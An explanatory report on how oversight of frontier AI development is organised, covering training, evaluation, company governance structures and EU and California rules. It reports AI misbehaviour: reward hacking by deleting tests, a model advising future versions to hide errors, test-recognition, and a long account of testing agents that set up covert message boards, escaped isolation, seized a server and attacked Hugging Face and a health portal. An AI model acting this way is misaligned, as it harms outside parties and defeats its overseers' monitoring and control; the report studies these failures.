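# How human oversight of frontier AI development is organised

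## What is overseen when a frontier model is built, and what does oversight consist of?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each company has to decide who watches the work, who reviews it, and who can stop it or have it changed. These arrangements are commonly called oversight. They cover how companies train a model, test it and use it internally, and the terms on which they release it to the public. Safety policies and outside testers long focused on the weeks just before release, but companies make many decisions earlier.

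### One model, from first data to public use

Work on a model starts with pretraining. The developer runs a very large collection of text, code and images through a neural network, and software adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds) until the network predicts well what comes next. This continuous process, called a training run, often lasts weeks, and engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. Before the run, somebody has to review the data and decide, for instance, whether to include detailed laboratory protocols for growing dangerous viruses. A developer that considers this only after the run cannot cleanly remove the knowledge from the model. It can pay for a second run, or it can train the model to refuse such questions and hope that users don't find a way around the refusals.

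A pretrained model continues text and does little else. To make it answer questions and carry out jobs, the developer trains it further. The part of this post-training that matters most for oversight is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program, a person or another model. Suppose the task is to repair some software, and the grader checks that no tests fail afterwards. A model that makes the repair gets full marks, but so does one that deletes the tests, and training then makes the model more likely to delete tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. Before a new task is added to the hundreds already in the run, someone should check whether it rewards cheating.

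Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that their developers did not intend. Its *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes what a developer can do when it finds a training problem late. The developer can fix the grader and restart from a checkpoint that predates the problem, which discards the training done since. Or it can continue the run and add new data meant to overwrite the bad behaviour. Each patch may be reasonable, but a developer that patches whenever it sees bad behaviour is in effect selecting for a model in which none is visible. Apollo's example is a developer that finds alarming passages in a model's written reasoning and responds by training on reasoning that looks better. After enough rounds, this is hard to distinguish from training the model to keep such passages out of its written reasoning.

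UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors from the user.

Staff test checkpoints throughout training, but evaluation becomes a separate stage as release approaches. Testers give the model questions or staged scenarios and study its responses. Some tests measure what the model can do, in hacking or biology for example, while others look for lying and similar conduct. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again that informs the decision on release.

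The response to a failed test in that cycle needs a reviewer. After reading Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 4 models, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected in *nostalgebraist's shortform* that a developer can run the same tests on many checkpoints and steer training until the model passes most of them. The released model then passes because it was steered to, so the pass is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. Nostalgebraist inferred that Anthropic keeps training until most tests pass; the company did not state this. Final tests also need a final or near-final checkpoint, so, as Apollo Research notes, each day of testing delays the release by a day, and anyone who finds a fault this late has to argue against a launch date.

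A company's staff often use a model to write code and run experiments well before the public sees it. During this internal deployment, someone must decide what the model can access or change, such as whether agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) can reach the open internet or edit the code that will train their successor. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a 2025 essay from the non-profit model evaluator METR, lists things such an agent might try, including sabotaging further AI research and copying its own parameters off company hardware. A company that finds out late has to reconstruct what the agent did and undo what it can, and withholding the public release helps with neither task.

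At release, the company decides who gets which abilities and with what safeguards. It may give the public a version that declines requests about hacking, or delay the launch. If it misjudges, it can still restrict a model that runs on its own servers, although some users will already have done damage. It can't take back parameters that it has published for anyone to download.

The system can also change after it is approved. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests testing a model again when its developer connects it to new tools such as web search, lengthens the text it can take in, or lets customers fine-tune it, and when outside research gives users ways to get more out of it. Someone has to judge which changes are big enough to require new tests. If that person wrongly dismisses a change as too small, the public will be using a system that nobody approved, even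 if the earlier version was approved with care.

### Four jobs under one word

People use "oversight" for four activities that call for different skills. One is reviewing a change before anyone makes it. In the earlier example of a grader that rewards a model for deleting tests, an engineer can read the task before it enters the run and try to think of the laziest way to get a full score. The fault is easiest to catch at this stage because doing so takes only some reading.

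Once a training run is under way, a fault shows up only in the model's attempts at its tasks, and there are far too many of these for people to read. The developer therefore sets up a monitor, usually another AI model, to read the attempts and flag what looks wrong, and a person has to review the flags. Overseeing a process while it runs in this way takes attention more than insight into any one task. It can also fail without anyone noticing, because a monitor that doesn't cover a run raises no flags about it.

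A gate is a point at which work may not continue until a named person or body approves. The approver rarely has time to look at the raw attempts and relies on a summary, which may be a safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough to go ahead. For the risk that a model works against its own developer, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims the developer must be able to make: training did not reward such subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, the model never tried it during internal deployment, and the developer would notice reasoning that led towards it. The claims about training and internal deployment concern the past, so nobody can establish them by testing the finished model, and the approver depends on what reviewers and monitors recorded earlier.

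The last part of oversight is checking afterwards whether the reviewing, watching and approving worked, for example whether anyone read the task and whether the monitor's flags reached the person who signed off. This is possible only if people kept records, so Apollo Research wants developers to log what staff observed and how they responded each time they intervened in a training run.

A company can do a lot of one of these and very little of another. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies. Nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development, whatever the release plans, once a model reaches the threshold the company calls Critical. Such gates work only if someone is watching closely enough to see that a model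 has met the condition, and someone with the authority to act hears about it.

### The Three Lines Model

Older industries have a standard scheme for dividing up this kind of work. It became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, three quarters of those who knew the scheme said their organisation followed it. The Institute of Internal Auditors publishes the best-known version, the Three Lines Model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) describes how the scheme would work in a company that builds frontier models.

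The first line is the people who build and run the models, and they are responsible for the risks. Schuett includes research leads and product managers in this group, with one executive, such as the chief technology officer, at the top. He advises against splitting the responsibility between two executives because that dilutes it. A research lead, for example, would have a new model tested for dangerous abilities and add safeguards if it has them.

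Specialists in risk, law and compliance form the second line. They help and challenge the builders. A risk team might write the company's procedure for assessing new models and then count incidents to see whether the procedure works.

The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of both the builders and the risk specialists. An auditor might sit in on a development team's meetings, interview its research lead, and report any shortcomings to the board of directors without going through management. Boards need these reports because most of their members work part-time and otherwise depend on information from the executives they are supposed to oversee.

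It is unclear whether a team of safety researchers belongs in the first or second line. Schuett observes that technical safety and ethics teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management, and thinks companies should arguably not give them second-line duties. He also counts a legal team as second line only if it advises without the power to decide. By the same logic, a safety specialist who can veto a training task belongs to the first line. This is a problem for anyone who wants reviewers to have both a veto and some distance from the builders.

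Most criticism of the Three Lines Model draws on experience in banking. The first line had incentives to put profit before caution. The second line was often too close to the first, or lacked the skill to challenge it, and might not realise that it saw only what the first line chose to show. Having several layers of control can also lead each layer to rely on the others. Schuett looked for good studies of whether the model reduces risk and found none. He still favours it because it could plausibly help by exposing risks that two teams each believe the other is handling. In 2023 he concluded from public information that neither the big technology companies nor the smaller AI laboratories had adopted it. The model is useful for asking who in a company does what, but nobody has shown that adopting it makes a company safer.

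### Why review at release comes too late

Testing before release comes from industries whose products mainly endanger their buyers. Crash tests suit cars, for example, because cars cause harm on the road. METR argued in January 2025 that advanced AI doesn't fit this pattern, and that research on dangerous pathogens is a better comparison because its strict precautions begin long before deployment.

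METR was writing about what might happen, but in July 2026 OpenAI published two reports, within two days, of incidents that had happened. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, a post by a specialist in verifying chips and autonomous vehicles, discusses them together. In one, a model misbehaved while OpenAI was using it internally. In the other, models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. Even a flawless review of the finished product would have come too late to prevent the damage in either case.

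Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) turns this into a general argument. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then a misaligned model might already have started running a copy of itself inside the company without permission, or tampered with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, including whether monitors cover every internal use and how staff respond to alerts. Testers cannot learn about these procedures by questioning the model.

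Apollo's remaining point is evaluation awareness, the ability of a model to recognise that it is being tested. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that OpenAI, Apollo and Anthropic have shown that frontier models can tell tests from real use with high reliability, and that some models reason about how to respond strategically. A model that passes a test at the end of development may therefore be safe, or it may have recognised the test. Testing earlier might help if a model goes through a phase in which it has bad aims but is still poor at hiding them. Apollo thinks this phase is likely but is very uncertain. It also concedes that, because no scheming model has yet been seen to emerge outside experiments, nobody knows how to test for one properly, even with perfect access.

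Apollo has a stake in the matter because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator (an outsider who works inside the company to assess it) when it published the argument. By November it had such an arrangement with OpenAI, announced in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The July incidents support its claim about timing better than its claim about outsiders. Someone needed to check that the test environment was secure before the hacking test began, but a well-placed OpenAI employee might have done that as well as an outsider. Review at release is still useful too, because that is when the public can start to misuse the model.

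Starting oversight earlier adds work, because a company releases a major model every few months but adds training tasks, starts tests and changes what agents may do all the time. Reviewers may sit inside the development teams, where they hear of a change before it happens, or together in a central team. There must be enough of them to keep up with the changes, or work will either queue up or go through unread. They may have the authority to stop a run, or only to advise those who can. They may answer to the managers whose work they review, to the board, or to an employer outside the company. The difficulty with independence, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is that internal teams know their systems deeply, while outside assessors bring a separate method and a fresh perspective. With enough access, an outsider can make up some of the difference in knowledge, but Apollo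 Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even embedded evaluators may achieve little if they have too few resources or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions.

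## Who oversees development inside the leading companies?

The leading AI companies mostly leave the final decision on a model to their executives. Staff write up what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, a committee or a senior officer gives an opinion, and the chief executive or a group of senior managers decides. The companies differ in who gives the opinion, how free that adviser is to disagree, and whether the board hears of a decision before it takes effect.

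Outsiders know about these arrangements mainly from the companies' published safety policies, usually called frameworks. METR compared twelve of them and found that each included something on accountability, but it counted stated intentions as well as bodies that already exist.

### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) gives the main advisory role to a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group. Before a deployment, staff run automated tests on the model and send the group a Capabilities Report. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can ask for deeper research if the tests leave this unclear. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make a known kind of severe harm significantly more likely, for example by helping a novice produce a known biological weapon. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could create an unprecedented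 route to severe harm.

For a model over a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could occur, the protections against each route to it, evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or conclude that the safeguards are too weak and propose better ones. OpenAI asks the group to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

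The recommendation then goes to the chief executive, or to someone he designates, who makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. He can also decide without the group. OpenAI states this explicitly and adds that the group has no power to "filibuster". He appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, which he can renew. This arrangement makes one person clearly responsible for the outcome and prevents a committee from delaying an urgent response by failing to agree. But a member who expects to recommend against a launch must consider that the chief executive controls the next appointment.

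The group does approve the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm and on which OpenAI bases its thresholds. It also has the final say on whether an unclear case falls under the framework. This power matters for agents that OpenAI uses only internally. The framework covers such an agent if it is a substantial advance in capability, and the group decides whether it is when that is unclear.

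Outsiders cannot easily judge how independent the members are, because OpenAI did not name them when it published the framework. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article from April 2025, a spokesperson said only that the group had been working for two months under an employee, Agarwal, who was in effect running all the governance work. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information, so they can find out if the chief executive went against the advice, which the public usually cannot do.

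There is also some doubt about who now prepares the assessments. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it does not seem to have done so. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was still preparing the next version in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for hacking.

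Meanwhile, OpenAI has changed its practice through shorter announcements. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. The company said it was working on a framework to codify this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review each time a model moves to a new stage, from research to employee use and then to public release. This extends oversight to the earlier period of development in which the July incidents happened. The advisory group's role is less certain than before. Under the 2025 framework, the group assesses every deployment in scope, whereas the November description says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The group may still see every important case, but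 this wording does not commit OpenAI to that. Covering three stages also requires many more determinations.

### What reaches OpenAI's board

OpenAI's board works through its Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024. The company's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become independent, with Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee at that point.

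In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee could delay a major release until safety concerns were resolved. The framework published two months later describes the powers a little differently. The committee has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can demand reports from the leadership, while the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. These powers don't oblige the chief executive to send the committee each assessment before he decides. If he doesn't, its members must know enough about what is happening to ask for the right report.

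OpenAI has since turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The committee belongs to the Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the committee covers the safety practices of the whole organisation, and that the Foundation appoints all of the business's directors and can replace them at any time. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, not on the board of the business he oversees. But the Foundation's board is not fully separate from the business, since Bret Taylor chairs both boards and Altman is one of the Foundation's eight directors in the June 2026 list.

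The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), is that the new corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. This gives directors legal cover to vote against a profitable release, but it doesn't help them if they never hear that there is a problem.

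Board members with technical knowledge are more likely to notice what a report leaves out. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and later worked on AI safety in government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he would serve on the Safety and Security Committee and that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. It's unusual for a new director to say this on the day he joins, and it suggests that the committee now has at least one member ready to disagree with management.

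Even insiders may find the division of oversight confusing. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, published an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a "Mission Advisory Council", on the grounds that all three are responsible for overseeing safety, but did not explain what the council does.

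### One officer at Anthropic, several councils at Google DeepMind

Anthropic gives a large part of the oversight to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the company's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer makes sure the company carries out the policy, receives employees' reports of violations and passes serious ones to the board. In October 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer.

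Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, had a chain of reports much like OpenAI's, with a Capability Report on what the model could do and a Safeguards Report on the protections. The process differed from OpenAI's in that the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision jointly with the chief executive instead of advising him. They could first seek opinions from inside and outside the company. If they chose to go ahead, they had to share the decision and the supporting material with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the company acted on it. The trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects some of the company's directors, and Anthropic designed the trust's share of the seats to grow into a majority.

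An officer who shares the decision is harder to ignore than a committee that gives advice. But Kaplan was also in charge of science at the company, so he was judging work he was partly responsible for. He belonged to the first of the three lines, by Schuett's reasoning. The board and the trust heard of each decision in advance, so they were better informed than OpenAI's framework guarantees. But their approval was not required, and they could have stopped a decision only by stepping in.

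Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026. The company describes version 3 as a comprehensive rewrite built on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its plans for safeguards, and Risk Reports, which assess the risk from its models. The steps described above show how Anthropic organised decisions until then, and may not match the current arrangement in every detail.

Google DeepMind divides oversight among several councils. Its framework is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Under the February 2025 version, staff draw up a response plan when tests show that a model is approaching one of these levels. The plan then goes for approval to a suitable governance body, such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, or the Trust and Compliance Council, which serves all of Google.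 The AGI Safety Council, which co-founder Shane Legg leads, periodically reviews how the company applies the framework.

These councils approve plans, so they formally have more power than OpenAI's advisory group. But Google does not specify in its framework which council handles which case, and an outsider can't tell who would be accountable for a bad decision. Schuett's warning against dividing responsibility between two executives applies at least as much to three councils. A company of Google's size may well have internal rules that settle this, but they aren't in the framework.

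### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Under Microsoft's framework of February 2025, staff grade a model's dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical. They send their assessment and a recommendation to the executives who run the company's AI governance programme, and those executives or their delegates make the decision. The recommendation has to argue that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft places this process under its ordinary corporate governance, including internal audit and the board. An older company can do this easily because it has had auditors for decades, but auditors who know accounts and data protection may not know much about frontier models.

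At Meta, under a framework from the same month, research and product teams assess the remaining risk with reviewers from other disciplines. A group of senior leaders then approves the model, requires more safeguards or asks for further tests. xAI's framework of August 2025 is the least definite of the six. The company planned to designate "risk owners" for the risks it had identified, and it introduced the whole document as describing procedures it "may utilize".

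| Company and date of the text | Who prepares the assessment | Who advises | Who decides | What reaches the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety staff | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Reports the board committee asks for; the board can reverse decisions |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (replaced February 2026) | Staff | Experts inside and outside, as needed | Chief executive with the Responsible Scaling Officer | Each decision to proceed, in advance; the trust hears too |
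| Google DeepMind, February 2025 (version 3 came later that year) | Staff | No separate adviser named | One or more councils | No route set out |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff | The same staff, through a recommendation | Executives for AI governance or their delegates | General board oversight and internal audit |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several disciplines | Senior leaders | No route set out |
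| xAI, August 2025 | "Risk owners", once designated | No adviser named | No decider named | No route set out |

### How complete are the written rules?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve such frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the matter, 50% if it gave a structured account with important gaps, and 100% if nobody could reasonably ask for more. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher initially scored governance and another scored everything else, then two more checked the results for consistency.

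Total scores were low, with Anthropic first at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI, and a median of 18%. On governance, which covers who makes decisions, who challenges them and who audits the process, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best rule from any of the twelve companies on every criterion. It would score 75% on governance, where the median is 20%, and this is the widest gap in the assessment. The gap makes it hard to blame the low governance scores on the novelty of AI, because a company that wants a risk officer or an audit function can look up how a bank or a competitor does it. Weak rules on measurement are more understandable, since nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks.

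The gaps are largest for roles that require independence from the people building the models. Only Anthropic described a role like an executive risk officer in any detail, and it scored 75% on that criterion. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere briefly mentioned something similar, and the median score was 0%. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, scored above 25% on having a board risk committee. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. The study also found that most frameworks leave unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Schuett had looked for the Three Lines Model at AI companies two years earlier and not found it, and most of the companies had still not written down its third line, internal audit.

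These scores measure written commitments, not practice. A company may run careful reviews without describing them publicly, or fail to carry out reviews that it has described. The study gives xAI as an example of such a failure, because it released its model Grok 4 without a model card although its framework promised to share evaluation results. The scores are also a poor measure of quality, because a company would get credit for promising an audit even if the auditor it chose knew too little to find anything.

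Google DeepMind's low score is probably partly due to this method. Stelling and colleagues placed it slightly below Meta overall, but it came above Meta in two other rankings, which also count published research and reports on individual models. Stelling and colleagues also disclose a possible bias, since SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance.

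The scores are also dated, because they apply to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten. Stelling and colleagues also left out Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, because they considered the older policy more comprehensive. OpenAI added a second framework in May 2026 and has been revising the first. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which company has the best rules today. The finding about the gap will probably remain valid for longer, because it depends on what the companies had collectively shown to be possible.

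### What the EU and California ask for

Until recently, a company faced no legal consequence for not describing its internal structure. This has changed in the European Union and California, in quite different ways.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code from 2025 that signatories can use to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Under the safety and security chapter, signatories must say who inside the company is responsible for what, and the code provides a model for dividing those responsibilities.

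A committee of the board, or a similar independent body, oversees the whole process by which the company assesses and reduces severe risks. The executives who run research or product development are responsible for the risks, and they can delegate parts of that responsibility to managers below them. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and cannot also run research or product development. Someone like a head of internal audit provides assurance by checking that the process is adequate and reporting to the board. The company must give all of these people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the job.

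This is effectively the Three Lines Model, though the code does not use that name. A signatory that follows the pattern can presume that it has met the commitment, while one that prefers another arrangement has to justify it. At Anthropic, for example, a Responsible Scaling Officer who is also chief science officer could own the risks under the code's pattern, but a different executive would have to monitor them. The code does not specify whether the safety specialists themselves should sit with the developers or apart from them, as long as the monitors answer to a separate executive.

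California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies most heavily to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the company's internal governance practices for making sure staff carry out its processes, and how it manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The law doesn't prescribe a structure, so a company with no internal audit can comply by describing what it has instead.

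OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, illustrates how much readers can learn from such documents. It serves as the company's framework under the Californian law and as the public summary of the framework OpenAI must have under the EU code. It makes the operating company, OpenAI OpCo, responsible for compliance in the United States and a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland, responsible for compliance in the EU. The Irish company's board of directors oversees severe risks "for EU purposes". OpenAI writes that its internal governance includes managing risks throughout a model's life and conducting legal and compliance reviews, and it refers readers to the appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for more detail.

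OpenAI does not say which executive owns the risks, which one monitors that owner, or who provides assurance to the board, although the EU code sets out all three roles. The full version of its framework, which the code requires, may include their names. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary are responsible for the models that OpenAI offers in Europe, but the parent company's chief executive decides on training and release, and the framework does not explain how the directors would overrule him.

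The same document has clearer rules for changing the framework. The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and of preparedness, and several other officers can propose an update, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board, and OpenAI must publish them with a justification within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues had complained that companies weakened their commitments without explanation, so outsiders could not tell a reasonable adjustment from a retreat. A public log of changes makes it easier to tell them apart, at least for the framework it covers.

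In California, a company that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for companies of this size, and Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The rule may even encourage vagueness, because a promise of "appropriate governance" is much harder to break than a promise that a named committee will review each training run before it starts. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, but argue that the frameworks exist to create this kind of accountability. The EU code is harder to evade because it names the roles that signatories must fill, but its public summaries can give as little detail as OpenAI's, so EU regulators may know who monitors whom at a company when its customers and most of its employees do not.

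## How has oversight failed in practice?

A company can fill every role that the EU code describes and still miss a problem. Someone has to see a sign of trouble, understand it, and tell a person who can act. Companies have failed at each of these steps. The best documented case is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, because OpenAI published a long account of what its staff saw and did.

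### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they set up a message board on the package server, an internal service from which they fetched software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, in which agents ran code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

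OpenAI's staff had seen signs of this behaviour for weeks. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August dates them as follows.

| Date | What staff saw | Who saw it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | An internal team | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | Network scanning, which staff traced to the hacking test and its message board | Security responders | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
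| 5 July | Agents in control of the package server | Incident responders | Staff rebuilt the server and tightened access; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public notice of an attack | OpenAI staff, as customers of Hugging Face | They asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | Security responders | Staff began stopping the test that day |
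| 20 July | Stolen credentials that Hugging Face recognised | Responders at both companies | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |

The board that the team saw in May showed two of the behaviours that made the July attack possible, more than six weeks before the attack. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to build such boards since at least May. They said this after the attack, so it doesn't show how many people knew at the time.

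Training continued in the meantime, which made the delay more harmful, because a model can learn from a fault in its training while a report about the fault awaits a response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that in one run, agents increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and the grader sometimes rewarded them for it. The research model behind most of the attack had also trained while the board was available.

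On 27 June, the people who received the alert investigated it and correctly identified the source, but they let the test continue. Perhaps this was because a model being tested for hacking will scan networks, and a security responder who finds no human intruder may reasonably conclude that nothing is wrong. Someone who studies how models misbehave might have been more worried that agents meant to be isolated were leaving each other messages.

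On 5 July, the responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package server, which was much harder to interpret as innocent. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and, the next day, reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. This was competent security work, but it addressed the flaw, not the behaviour of the models that had used it. OpenAI's responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about it or see why communication between agents mattered.

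OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, according to METR. Agents had reached the internet again by the early hours of 8 July and had a new message board later that day.

Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion by itself, as KQED reported, days before OpenAI understood its own part in it. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer that thought it might be a victim. The alert on 19 July concerned a different attack, by agents on OpenAI's internal systems. Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later, and in the meantime agents read 956 stored secrets. When OpenAI then warned Hugging Face about some stolen credentials it had found, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI found out that it was responsible. OpenAI's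 own monitoring started the investigation, but OpenAI needed information from Hugging Face to establish what the agents had done.

OpenAI had AI monitors that read models' reasoning, but it used them mostly on the agents its employees used for coding, and much less on training and testing. The company says that the monitor it has since deployed would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI is making the claim in hindsight, and a page alone would not have been enough. A person also received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. OpenAI's new rule for such alerts is probably the more important repair, because it changes the default from continuing to pausing. The people paged are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

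Nobody outside OpenAI has verified this account of who knew what. METR's investigators worked inside the company for six days, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and response from the investigation, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group under state law on unfair business practices and public nuisances. No court has yet tested the allegations in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

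Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped the test environment, did not follow its internal policies, and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He blames a culture that puts growth and speed before safety. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. By his account, the company answered his subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

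In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened, and said the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

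OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", but the two sides disagree about why that did not happen. If staff missed the signs, better monitors and clearer rules for escalation should help. If managers ignored them because stopping would have delayed a model, those changes will help much less, because the people who receive the next alert will have the same reasons to continue. The decision of 27 June does not fit either explanation very well, since staff examined the sign and judged it acceptable. To prove his claim about culture, Bonta would need evidence of what the people who let the tests continue were told, and what they expected to happen to them if they stopped the work. The published reports contain little about this, but internal messages might, if the court orders OpenAI to produce them.

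### The Australian Medicare portal

California attributes several other attacks to OpenAI's agents, including some on foreign government databases that store sensitive health information. The Australian Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance system, fits this description. It was accessed in June 2026, the access was discovered in August, and the Australian government was notified on 10 September.

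The case involved two separate delays. Nobody discovered the access for roughly two months, which points to weak monitoring. During August OpenAI was reviewing millions of past runs for misbehaviour, but a search of that kind can only find incidents after they have happened. Then at least ten days, and possibly almost six weeks, passed between the discovery and the notice. This second delay is harder to blame on technology, since in July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the same day that it found the stolen credentials.

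Until a company tells a government that an agent has been in a health system, the government cannot check what the agent read or close the route it used. The longer it waits, the more of its own records may be gone. The company, however, may want to be sure of the facts first. On 16 September, six days after the notice, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents. According to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, which cites Reuters, the company promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". This is the right correction if the delay in August happened because OpenAI wanted to be certain.

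### Tests that reached real companies

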